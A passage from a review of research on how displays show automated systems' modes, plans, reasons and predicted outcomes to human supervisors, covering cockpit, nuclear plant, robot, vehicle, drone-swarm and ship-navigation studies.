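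The same flight included a real mode change. When pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft does not start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the twenty pilots made sure they had the right mode, VNAV PTH, before that point. Nine of the other sixteen had looked at the wrong label and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

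Under N-SEEV, those nine pilots would count as having noticed the label, because they looked at it. Mumaw and Billman give two possible explanations for why they did not act. Some may have looked without registering that the label read ALT. This is called inattentional blindness. In its best-known demonstration, viewers followed part of the action in a video, and about half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Other pilots may have read the label correctly but not known what it meant for the descent. A brighter label might help the first group but not the second, while a message such as "will not descend at planned point" could help both.

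SEEV may also explain why pilots prefer other instruments. Speed and altitude change constantly and show directly what the aircraft is doing, so pilots can often work out the mode from them. In a 2001 study that Sarter reviews, five pilots accurately remembered altitude, speed and position when the experimenters interrupted the flight. They knew that a mode was active, but often not which one. Pilots cannot infer the mode from the aircraft's behaviour while two modes produce the same behaviour. In level cruise, for example, the altimeter reads the same in VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH until the descent should begin.

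Designers can use this habit by marking mode changes where pilots already look. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a display that draws a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when a mode change affects it. The study, which had 20 participants, reports better situation awareness than with the traditional display. It found differences in pupil size, in how long and how often participants looked at things, and in mental demand. These results are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence that pilots would notice a wrong mode.

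### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Nuclear plant operators face the cockpit problem on a larger scale, with hundreds of components under some automatic control. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole plant.

The automation in the first two experiments worked on individual components. It included controllers that hold a quantity such as a water level steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and small automatic programs. The more transparent interface showed what the automation was doing beside the component concerned. Crews using it responded faster to both minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and rated the work as less complex. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the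 package also included separate displays for detailed monitoring and spoken messages, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the information beside the components. Self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures and started the plant from cold while the crew supervised it. The more transparent version added separate displays that showed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and a history of earlier ones. Crews without these displays had to work out what the automation was doing from the state of the plant. The extra displays did not clearly improve responses to disturbances, goal achievement or situation awareness, and workload did not change. Crews with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and checked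 system information less often.

The third experiment changed the type of automation along with the layout, and the crew's job changed from operating the plant to watching automation operate it, so the result has more than one possible explanation. Under SEEV, the layout could explain it, because a separate display takes effort to look at and operators aren't looking at the plant while they read it. But operators may check less simply because a tidy list of completed steps reassures them. Skraaning and Jamieson stress the type of automation, and advise caution in extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the procedure automation and show each of its steps beside the pump or valve it is operating. Until someone does, the third experiment is a reason to be wary of adding a separate "what the agent is doing" screen,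 but only weak evidence about where else to put that information.

### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who has been away from the screen, or busy with another vehicle, misses the flickers and movements that mark changes. One remedy is a list of changes such as Change History EXplicit (CHEX), a table beside a radar picture that records when each change happened, which aircraft it concerned and what changed. When the operator selects a row, the software circles that aircraft on the radar. In a 2005 study where participants' only task was to report changes, people using CHEX detected them faster and more accurately than people using any of four other aids, which included instant replays and markers with a popping sound.

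*Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested the table in a task with more duties. Fifty-one students defended a simulated warship. They classified approaching aircraft by threat, decided which were most urgent and fired at hostile ones, while also watching for aircraft that turned hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9% of these critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But students with the table more often looked at a changed aircraft, or its entry in the table, without reacting. They also rated their mental load higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often.

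In a second experiment with 39 other students, the simulation did the classifying, so the students only had to report critical changes. This time, students who had the table missed far fewer changes (a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations), responded faster and rated their mental load lower (6.0 versus 7.2). They spent 11.5% of the time looking at the table, compared with 2.4% for the busier students in the first experiment.

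The table's contents probably explain much of this. Each four-minute run contained 33 changes, eight of them critical, and the table listed them all in the same style. An operator can't read through such a list while defending a ship, though they could with nothing else to do. *Supporting dynamic change detection* suggests moving the most important changes to the top or giving them stronger colours, but notes that the software would sometimes rank them wrongly.

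CHEX was partly meant for people returning from an interruption, but participants in the 2016 experiments never left the screen and came back. If the drone holds its position until its operator has caught up, the situation resembles the second experiment, and a full list should help. If the mission continues meanwhile, the situation looks more like the first experiment, as it may for someone switching between several software agents. A short list of the changes that still matter seems better in that case, but this has not been tested.

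### An alert that reduced intervention

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) found that remote operators of automated vehicles became more likely to intervene when the experimenters removed a visual alert. The operators' interface indicated how likely a vehicle was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer showed how long it had been stationary, and the alert appeared after ten seconds. The experimenters had expected that, without the alert, operators would miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

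The study's explanation is that people supervising a machine feel pressure to act, and clear feedback about its state reassures them that they can wait. This restraint is useful when a stationary vehicle is only waiting for a gap in traffic, as long as operators still step in when a vehicle is really stuck. Another possible explanation is that operators were used to the alert, which was missing only some of the time, and took its absence as a sign that something had gone wrong.

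## Showing what the system is about to do

Li and colleagues distinguish between a system's immediate action, its short-term sequence of actions and its long-term goal, and advise designers not to mix them in a single cue. Suppose a drone looking for hazards ahead of a convoy turns east to avoid a storm. The action is the turn, the sequence is the route round the storm and back to the road, and the goal is still to look for hazards. An arrow on the drone's symbol would show the operator the turn, but it would look the same if the drone had left the convoy and was flying home.

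### Lines, icons, timelines and lists

Interfaces often show a vehicle's plan as a route line on an overhead map, where the operator can compare it with the road, the storm and any closed airspace. The style of the line can also show whether the plan is in force. Chen and colleagues describe FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface for unmanned vehicles, which draws possible routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms the plan. The convoy's operator could then see at once whether the drone is waiting for approval. A drone with authority to re-route itself would need another line style, because a solid line would suggest that the operator had agreed to a route the drone chose alone.

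A plain route line doesn't show how high the drone will fly or when it will reach each point. Two routes of equal length can take very different times if one runs into a headwind. Labels can add times and altitudes, but putting both at every waypoint soon makes the map hard to read.

Goal icons are simpler. A marker on the stretch of road the drone is due to inspect next takes up little space and shows the operator where the drone is going, but not which route it will take. A timeline typically has a row for each vehicle, with each task drawn as a bar along it, so the operator can easily see which tasks overlap and when a vehicle will be free. The operator has to look elsewhere to find out where the vehicle will be during each task.

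A step list shows the order of actions and works even when their exact times can't be predicted. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Agent Mallard, a program that plans instructions for aircraft and ties them to conditions instead of clock times, such as turning left once two aircraft are more than five nautical miles apart. If the wind slows one of them, the instruction is still correct, but a timeline that put the turn at 14:23 would be wrong. A step list could show the operator which condition the program is waiting for.

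| Form | What the operator can see quickly | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Route line on a map | Where the drone will go | When it will get there, and at what height |
| Goal icon | What it is trying to reach | Which way it will go |
| Timeline | When each task starts and ends | Where the drone will be meanwhile |
| Step list | What comes next, and what has to happen first | Where each step happens and how long it takes |
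| Path drawn into the scene | Whether it will come through the place in view | What it will do out of view |

These strengths and gaps follow from what each form shows, not from an experiment comparing all five. None of the forms shows why the system chose the plan.

### Drawing the path into the scene

An operator who sees a robot's planned path as a line on a map has to work out where that line runs in the real world. Augmented reality (AR) overlays computer graphics on a person's view of their surroundings, so it can show the path where the robot will travel. This mostly helps people who work beside a robot and can see it, or at least the room it is in.

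In an early test of the idea, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, had people do tasks while a small drone flew around them. The participants wore AR headsets that showed where the drone would go next. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, which includes an interview with one of the researchers, describes three of the designs:

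- NavPoints drew lines from the drone to its next few destinations. Each destination was a sphere with a shadow on the floor below it and two timers, one for the drone's arrival and one for its departure. Smaller spheres ran along the lines at the speed the drone would fly.
- Arrow sent an arrowhead along the drone's exact path a few seconds ahead of it, with a line trailing behind.
- Gaze covered the drone with a large eyeball that looked towards the next destination.

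*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) reports that augmented reality improved efficiency over a baseline in which people saw only which way the drone was facing. People did best with NavPoints, which combines a route line, a set of goal icons and a timeline in one picture, and they also liked it most. Because the three were shown together, the result doesn't show which of them people used. One participant could tell from the eyeball design where the drone was heading but found it unnerving.

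Walker and colleagues dropped two other designs after pilot tests. One put virtual walls around the drone's future path, but the walls kept appearing and disappearing as the drone moved, which cluttered the view and confused people. The other drew the path on the floor and, like a map, didn't show the drone's height.

*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether people understood a plan. In the experiment, 32 people judged whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Half of the movements would. In one condition, participants watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. In the other two, the arm stayed still and participants saw a trail of its future positions, either on a monitor or through a headset that drew the trail over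 the real table.

| | Watching the arm move | Plan on a monitor | Plan in a headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Time to judge | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |

The headset was significantly better than the monitor on every measure. The monitor was not significantly better than just watching the arm, even though it let people study the whole movement in advance. This suggests that a correct plan can be of little use if it is shown in the wrong place.

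However, part of the headset's advantage may have come from a better view of the blocks. People using the headset saw the real blocks, while people using the monitor saw a cloud of points from a depth sensor and had to rotate it with a mouse and keyboard to see behind things. Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four.

Later work also shows that the position of a graphic matters. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) concerns what a robot can see, which limits what it can do next. In the experiment, 41 people asked a robot to hand over objects. Without graphics, 66% of their requests were for objects within the robot's field of view. With AR blocks placed where the objects were, the figure rose to 95%, but people took slightly longer (11.4 seconds, up from 9.6). Blocks close to the robot's eyes raised it only to 71%. People's average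 confidence was about the same without graphics (5.7) as with the blocks near the objects (5.9), so people without graphics had little sense of how often they were wrong.

Drawing a robot's path into the scene may still not help people predict what it will do next. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work with a robot dog in a mock search-and-rescue task. The robot explored a cluttered room and marked tables where a person was needed, and the participant walked from one marked table to the next. Half the participants had a phone with a map, and half wore AR glasses that drew graphics in the room and showed a small map in the corner of their view. Both groups saw the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path as a row of red arrows.

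The experimenters froze the task three times and asked six questions each time, following the SAGAT method. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people using AR knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 using a phone. AR did not reliably improve answers to questions that required people to understand or predict the robot's movements, such as which part of the room it would go to next. It also did not significantly affect answers to any of the nine questions about the surroundings, where a toy car crossed the participant's path and there was an obstacle at head height.

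Eye tracking offers an explanation. People with AR spent less time looking at the small map than the others spent looking at the phone, but they spent much of the time saved looking at the graphics in the room rather than the room itself. They were also somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 out of 5, against 2.5), although the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, AR made people more confident about their surroundings without making them more aware of them.

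The two AR experiments asked people to predict different things, which may explain their different results. Rosen and colleagues asked whether a path would hit a block, and the overlay drew the path through or past that block. Qu and colleagues asked for the robot's next region, which may have been beyond the end of the arrows. A goal icon might have answered that question better than a path, whether on a phone or in the room. Both groups in Qu and colleagues' experiment had the same information about the robot's plan, so it doesn't test whether showing a plan is better than hiding it.

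### What the car sees and where it will drive

Drivers who supervise an automated car can see its plan on a head-up display, which projects graphics onto their view through the windscreen. In *From Awareness to Intent*, a 2026 driving-simulator study with 48 drivers, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested whether such graphics help when the car fails silently, which means it misses a hazard or plans a path through it, and gives no warning. Each driver faced six of these failures and had to notice each one and take over.

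Twelve drivers saw no graphics. Another twelve saw labelled, coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. A third group of twelve saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. The last twelve saw both the boxes and the path. When the car failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both.

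Drivers who had only the boxes rated their situation awareness highest. They rated it 0.61 points higher than drivers without graphics and 0.45 points higher than drivers who had both the boxes and the path. The average rating in the study was 5.2, and the highest was 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too cluttered.

The planned path raised trust the most. Compared with no graphics, it raised trust by 15.5 points when shown alone and by 20.8 points when shown with the boxes, on ratings that ranged from 0 to 91. But drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car had failed, so the path may have made them more comfortable with a system they needed to watch closely.

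Drivers took over in time in about 85% of events, and neither the boxes nor the path had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues' statistical model instead supports an indirect effect, in which the graphics improve awareness and awareness improves takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so part of the link between awareness and takeovers may come from the outcome affecting the rating. With only twelve drivers per display, the study could also easily have missed a moderate direct benefit.

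The visibility of the hazard itself mattered more. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first. That is a large difference, because the average driver took over only 1.1 seconds before it would have been too late.

The study is a reason to show the obstacles and weather the convoy's drone has detected, as well as its route. An operator who sees only the route can't tell whether the drone has planned around a mast or failed to detect it. Even with these markings, the operator still has to notice when one is missing, which is harder than noticing one that is there.

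### Plans that the operator can edit

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator change the plan, not just look at it as in the earlier examples. The system controls two robot arms at a table. The operator types an instruction such as "clean up the table", and a large language model turns it into a list of steps, for example picking up a cup and placing it in a box. The operator can open a step to see the smaller movements inside it, play it in a simulation, move it within the list or change where the arm will put an object down. The real arms move only when the operator runs the plan.

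Thirty-five people each did one kitchen task with three versions of the interface. The plainest version hid the step list, so people could change the plan only by rewriting the instruction. Another showed the main steps but didn't let people open or edit them. The full version had every feature, including steps that people could open and edit. All three versions let people watch a simulation of the plan, so even without the list they had some idea of what the arms would do.

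The full version got higher ratings than the version without a list for both control (3.50 against 3.15) and transparency (4.77 against 4.34). Just showing the main steps made no significant difference to either rating. People also revised their plans more often with the full version, about seven times on average against about four with each of the others.

Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to work with it. That is plausible, but the full version also revealed more of the plan than the read-only list did. They didn't test a list that people could open but not edit, which might have done as well. They measured transparency with a questionnaire and didn't ask participants to predict what the arms would do. The interfaces also didn't differ significantly in how many parts of the task people completed.

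In their comments, some participants said they used the list to find out how the model had interpreted their words, and then rewrote the instruction. Others found it easier to enter a position as a number than to describe it. Six participants were frustrated that similar instructions could lead to different plans. Showing the plan doesn't prevent this inconsistency, but it gives users a chance to notice it before the arms move.

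Editing also added to users' workload, which was 37.9 out of 100 with the full version and 29.9 with the read-only list. When Schroder and colleagues looked at the tasks separately, the increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three. One participant who did that task found the extra controls unnecessary because the positions were already correct. For simple tasks, it may be better to hide the details until the user asks for them.

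### Drawing each machine or drawing the group

When one person supervises many machines, the designer also has to decide whether to show a plan for each machine or one plan for the group. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a concept that does both, for fighter pilots who manage several drones from the cockpit. A map shows the intended path of every drone. Beside it, a small panel summarises the whole plan with bars for expected success, objectives and risk, and icons that are grey when all is well and turn yellow or red when something is wrong. Clicking the timing icon opens a timeline of every drone's tasks.

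The same screen also lets the pilot compare plans. In one example with eight drones, an air-defence missile system appears near the target and the planning software offers two alternatives. The map shows one in blue and the other in brown, so the pilot can see which drone would go to which target under each, and the two timelines appear side by side. Several fighter pilots contributed to the design, but Ernst and colleagues have yet to evaluate it with pilots. Earlier simulator studies found that airline and drone pilots could accurately spot abnormal states with this style of icon, but that is a different task from choosing between two plans.

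Eight lines on a map are manageable, but with forty drones the lines would cross so often that the operator could hardly follow any one of them. The designer could instead draw an outline around the swarm and a single arrow for its direction. The operator could then quickly see where the swarm is going, but might miss a few drones that are going somewhere else. If two of the forty stray three kilometres in the same direction, the centre of the swarm moves by only 150 metres, which is easy to overlook on a large map. An outline stretched to include the two would be easier to notice, but would suggest that the swarm covers ground where there are almost no drones.

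One compromise is to draw the group as an outline and give a separate line only to machines that depart from the group's plan. This keeps the map clear while the machines follow the plan. But the operator then depends on the software to decide what counts as a departure, and a whole swarm following a bad plan would look normal.

Research on swarm interfaces bears only indirectly on this choice. Ernst and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of 27 papers by Hocraffer and Nam, who concluded that more automation and customisation seem to reduce the operator's workload and improve awareness. They also advised against making operators switch tasks often, which is an argument against showing forty separate plans if the operator has to check them one by one. But these conclusions are about how people control a swarm, and they don't establish that people predict its movements better from an outline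 than from individual lines.

### Trajectories by default and reasoning on request

Air traffic controllers supervise many aircraft at once but can't treat them as a swarm, because each one needs its own instructions. Kent and colleagues propose a deliberately sparse display for controllers working with a program called Agent Mallard. The display would show every aircraft's intended trajectory and mark each point where the program expects to issue an instruction. It would also list instructions ready for the controller to review and show conflict alerts with a suggested solution.

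The program would show its reasoning only when the controller asked for it. More detailed views, meant mainly for training and for reviewing the program's decisions, show the sequence of conditions and actions for one aircraft, or a history that links each conflict to the strategy the program chose. In one example, two aircraft will come too close in about 13 minutes. The controller can drag a time slider to watch both move. The radar picture shows their positions, and a separate panel below shows their heights, which a route line on a map leaves out.

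Kent and colleagues argue that controllers mainly need to check whether the planned trajectories keep aircraft apart, and that showing all the reasoning during routine work would burden them for no benefit. This seems sensible when a plan looks wrong, since the controller has a reason to ask for the reasoning. It is less reassuring when a plan looks fine but depends on bad data, such as an outdated wind forecast, because nothing on the default display would prompt the controller to ask.

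Because the program checks its plans every few seconds, the trajectories on the screen could also keep jumping about, which would make them as hard to follow as Walker and colleagues' virtual walls. Once the program has moved an aircraft to one side to avoid a conflict, it cannot move it back until the conflict has passed. Kent and colleagues introduced this rule to stop the planner from getting stuck in a loop, but it should also help keep the lines on the screen from flipping between left and right.

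UK controllers have walked through the program's logic in sample scenarios and found that it broadly matched their own reasoning. Prototypes of the sparse and detailed displays exist but have not yet been tested with controllers. Kent and colleagues list the right amount of information for routine work as an open question.

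## Showing why the system chose its plan

A display can explain a drone's turn to the east in two ways. It can show what limits any route, such as the storm, closed airspace and the distance the fuel allows, so that the operator sees the route ahead was blocked. Or it can state the planner's reason, for example "storm on planned route". The two explanations often agree, but they help the operator catch different mistakes.

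### Drawing the limits of the work

Ecological interface design is the best-known method for drawing such limits. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it around 1990, at first for industrial plants. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people and animals steer largely by what they can see directly, without working it out. A driver, for instance, can see how far the clear road extends and roughly whether the car could stop within it. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that control rooms typically displayed all the data operators needed, but didn't arrange it to make such limits stand out.

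A water tank is a simple example. The amount of water in it follows a rule:

change in volume = inflow − outflow

A conventional panel might show an inflow of 12 litres a minute, an outflow of 9, and the water level as three separate readings. An ecological display can show the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. When more water flows in than out, the line leans, and the operator expects the level to rise. If the line leans that way while the level falls, either the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong. The display can reveal a leak the designer didn't foresee because it shows how the level should respond to the flows.

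To find out which rules to draw, the designer analyses the work itself before thinking about screens. The usual tool is an abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. A simplified version for the convoy's drone might look like this:

| Level | The convoy's drone |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find hazards before the convoy reaches them |
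| Laws and priorities | Fuel left against fuel needed; the drone's lead over the convoy |
| General functions | Flying, looking, reporting |
| What the equipment can do | Top speed, camera range in rain, radio range |
| Physical layout | Positions of the drone, road, storm and convoy |

The designer can read down the table to learn how the drone achieves its purpose, and up to learn what each part is for. The storm's position matters because rain shortens the camera's range, so the convoy could enter an unchecked stretch of road. The designer looks for links like these that operators need but can't see, and makes them visible.

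Van Paassen and colleagues describe two cockpit displays built this way. The first helps pilots avoid terrain. It shows the land ahead with a line marking the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain, so the pilot can see whether a ridge rises above that line. Other marks show what a climbing turn would achieve. The second display, for flight planning, outlines the area where the pilot could place a waypoint and still arrive on time. Both would be useful in an aircraft with no automatic planner, but if there is one, the pilot can check its plan against the same marks.

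Each of these displays covers only one time span. The terrain display accounts for the few seconds an aircraft needs to pull up, which the planning display can leave out. In 2018, van Paassen and colleagues wrote that designers had yet to produce an integrated interface that covered several time spans. The convoy's operator would need one, because a turn that looks safe for the next minute may leave the drone without enough fuel to get home.

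Chen and colleagues cite nine publications and conclude that ecological displays consistently helped operators understand an automated system and predict its behaviour. This evidence is encouraging, but it includes Vicente and Rasmussen's early work, which partly sets out the theory, so the nine publications are not all independent tests.

### Why a planner skips the nearest vehicle

Some limits on a plan are easy to see on an ordinary map. If a route bends around a marked threat, the operator can tell why. Limits that have nothing to do with position are harder to see. If a suspicious object appears on the road and the planner sends a drone from 20 km away when another is only 6 km away, the choice looks like a mistake on the map.

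Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, suggest changing the vehicle icons. The sooner a vehicle could reach the target, the larger its icon, and the better its sensors suit the task, the more opaque the icon. With three invented drones, the result would be:

| Drone | Distance | Speed | Time to target | Sensors | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 km | 60 km/h | 6 min | Poorly suited | Medium and faint |
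| B | 20 km | 240 km/h | 5 min | Well suited | Large and solid |
| C | 12 km | 90 km/h | 8 min | Well suited | Small and solid |

The operator can see at a glance why the planner chose B. B has the largest icon, and the icon for A, the nearest drone, is faint. On a conventional display, the operator would have to click on each drone, read its speed and sensors in a pop-up box, and remember them while opening the next one. This is tedious with three drones, and most operators probably wouldn't do it with twelve.

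The icons are a design example, and they have some likely drawbacks. A drone that is no use for the task appears small and faint, even though another aircraft could still collide with it. The icons also don't show how the planner balances speed against sensors. If the fastest drone had a mediocre camera and the slowest an excellent one, the operator could see both facts but not why the planner chose one drone over the other.

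Another of Kilgore and Voshell's examples shows the operator the rule a vehicle follows when it loses radio contact. Depending on its equipment and instructions, the vehicle may continue on its course or head for a preset emergency landing site. A typical display marks only where and when contact ended. Their display shows the path this particular vehicle should now be following, its estimated progress, and where it would turn if contact returned. The operator couldn't work out the path from the weather or terrain, because it depends on how someone set up the vehicle.

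### Which mistakes the operator can catch

The two kinds of explanation differ most clearly when the planner is wrong. The table compares what the convoy's operator could learn from each in four cases.

| Planner's mistake | Display of the limits | Planner's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has overlooked a second storm | The new route visibly crosses the storm | Only the first storm is mentioned |
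| It is using an old storm report | The mistake is visible only if the display has newer weather data | "Storm on planned route" conflicts with what the operator has heard |
| It gives too much weight to saving fuel | The route looks possible | "Chosen to save fuel" gives the mistake away |
| It relies on a faulty fuel gauge | The drone's range is wrong on the display too | The fuel figure looks normal |

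A display of the limits is best for catching plans that can't work, including those that fail for a reason the planner never considered. A stated reason is better for catching a workable plan chosen on bad grounds, but only if the operator knows something that conflicts with that reason, as in the earlier example of an intelligence report that made one of the planner's constraints irrelevant.

Neither helps much with the faulty gauge, because both use the same reading. Kilgore and Voshell's icons could fail in the same way. If the planner wrongly rated a good camera as poor and the display used that rating, the drone's icon would turn faint and the planner's wrong choice would look right.

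### Two experiments with a simulated convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on the effect of stating a system's reasons. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, a program called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the participant accepted or refused. Sometimes a commander had sent a message that the hazard had cleared, so the right decision was to refuse. Participants also had to watch camera pictures for threats and answer questions. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units.

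In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 each completed three half-hour missions. Six of RoboLeader's 18 suggestions were wrong. Twenty participants saw only the suggestions. Another twenty also saw the reason for each one, and the last twenty saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
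|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct rejection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |

Participants who saw no reason accepted about half of the wrong suggestions, as they would have by chance. Showing a reason reduced these wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the report undid about 70% of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. Results also varied widely between participants. Seventeen people accepted none of the six wrong suggestions, and 15 of them had seen reasons. Eight people accepted all six, and six of them had seen no reasons.

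RoboLeader's reason helped participants reject incorrect advice, whereas in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display mainly helped students accept correct advice. The reason may have helped because participants could check it. "Dense fog" is easy to compare with a commander's message that the fog has cleared, while a bar graph of a planner's calculation can't be checked this way. The reason may also have reminded people of a message they had read and forgotten.

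Wright and colleagues treat wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, which may be a little harsh. Participants knew only that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original, so a busy person who accepted a needless detour had little reason to think it would do any harm.

Showing the age of the report may have done harm by overloading or confusing participants, and Wright and colleagues mention both possibilities. Confusion seems more likely, because the age added only a few words and the simulation paused while participants decided. If a report of fog is four hours old, it is hard to know whether the fog is still there and how much weight to give the report. Participants who couldn't tell may have left the decision to RoboLeader. Marking a reason as "confirmed" or "contradicted by a newer message" might help more, because the operator wouldn't have to interpret its age, but the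 experiment didn't test this.

In the second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. Participants could therefore compare the routes themselves, and the reason RoboLeader gave now had little effect on complacency. Adding the age of the report still seemed harmful, since people performed worse and decided faster.

Wright and colleagues also measured participants' spatial ability, control of attention, working memory and attitudes to automation. Differences in such traits were associated with differences in complacency, route decisions, trust and situation awareness.

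One interpretation is that a stated reason matters most when operators can't see the situation themselves. Once the map shows the hazards on both routes, the reason partly repeats that information, and the operator's ability to compare the routes matters more. But the second experiment also gave people more to compare, which made it a different task. A single experiment that varied both the map and the reason would be a better test.

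### Ship navigators and the time it takes to understand

Professionals may also benefit from seeing a system's reasoning, but it takes them time. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They worked through 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, showing different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

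Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor would need, then developing the display in workshops with five. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) sets out the resulting approach, which divides the information into layers. In a crossing encounter, for example, the layers cover what the system has perceived (another ship crossing from the right), its reasoning (the collision rules require it to keep clear), its decision (to give way) and its planned action (a turn to the right).

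In the 2024 experiment, greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally had a negative effect, but greater transparency removed its effect on how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning. Some of this benefit may come simply from reading the reasoning on the screen.

However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. The delay could matter if the other ship is two minutes away, though perhaps not if it is twenty. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical work. Designers could show the decision and planned action first and put the reasoning where the navigator can look next. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so the experiment did not show whether the extra understanding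 would help them stop a bad manoeuvre.

Another ship study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), gives some grounds for doubt. It found that adding layers of information did not improve awareness evenly across all three levels. Participants tended to make passive decisions and preferred the layers that supported projection.

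Operators may understand a system's reasons more easily when they also see the outcomes it predicts. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review an experiment in which people monitored a supply-carrying robot while watching a virtual environment for threats. An icon showed the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time or resources. People understood the robot's reasoning better when the display also showed the robot's predictions.

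### When the reason is the operator's own workload

The workload panel that Vogl and colleagues tested with Army aviators explained the automation's actions differently, by showing the aviator's own estimated workload. The "opaque" display hid this panel, leaving aviators with only a set of switches for the automation. A model estimated workload from how much the aviator's current tasks interfered with one another, so the estimate could be wrong about how a particular aviator was coping.

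Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload. They recommend hiding it by default in demanding phases of flight and making the information available on request. But the averages they print give little support for this conclusion, just as they didn't support the one about projection:

| | Panel hidden | Panel visible |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
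| Score for watching warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The difference in self-rated workload was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were, and both favour the visible panel. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of these two scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may have caused the confusion. The study is therefore weak evidence for hiding the system's reasons. It doesn't establish that showing them is better either, because the panel also contained controls.

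How control was transferred affected comprehension more than the panel did. In half the blocks, the system suggested a transfer by turning a switch red or green, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other half, the system transferred control itself. SAGAT comprehension averaged about 0.84 out of 1 when aviators decided and 0.64 when the system did. Measures of trust also depended on whether the aviator or the system decided, but the panel had no significant overall effect on them.

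One comprehension question asked which jobs had been automated in the preceding period, and people are likely to remember switches they pressed themselves. That probably explains part of the difference, but operators still need to know which jobs have been automated. Asking the convoy's operator to approve each detour might similarly help them keep track of the drone's plan, but it wouldn't be enough to stop bad detours. Wright and colleagues' participants had to decide on every route change, and those who saw no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

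## Showing predicted outcomes

The convoy's operator may agree that the drone should detour around the storm but still need to know whether it will have enough fuel afterwards and whether it will be back over the road before the convoy arrives. A route line doesn't show either of these predicted outcomes, which belong to level 3 of the SAT model.

### How a predictor display works

A predictor display takes the current state of a system, applies a model of how that state changes, and draws the result at a chosen time ahead. For movement in a straight line, a simple model is

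predicted position = current position + speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

A drone flying at a steady 20 metres a second will be 600 metres further on in 30 seconds. If it starts at that speed but accelerates at half a metre per second squared, it will go another 225 metres in that time. The display can show this predicted movement as a line from the drone's nose, 825 metres long on the scale of the map.

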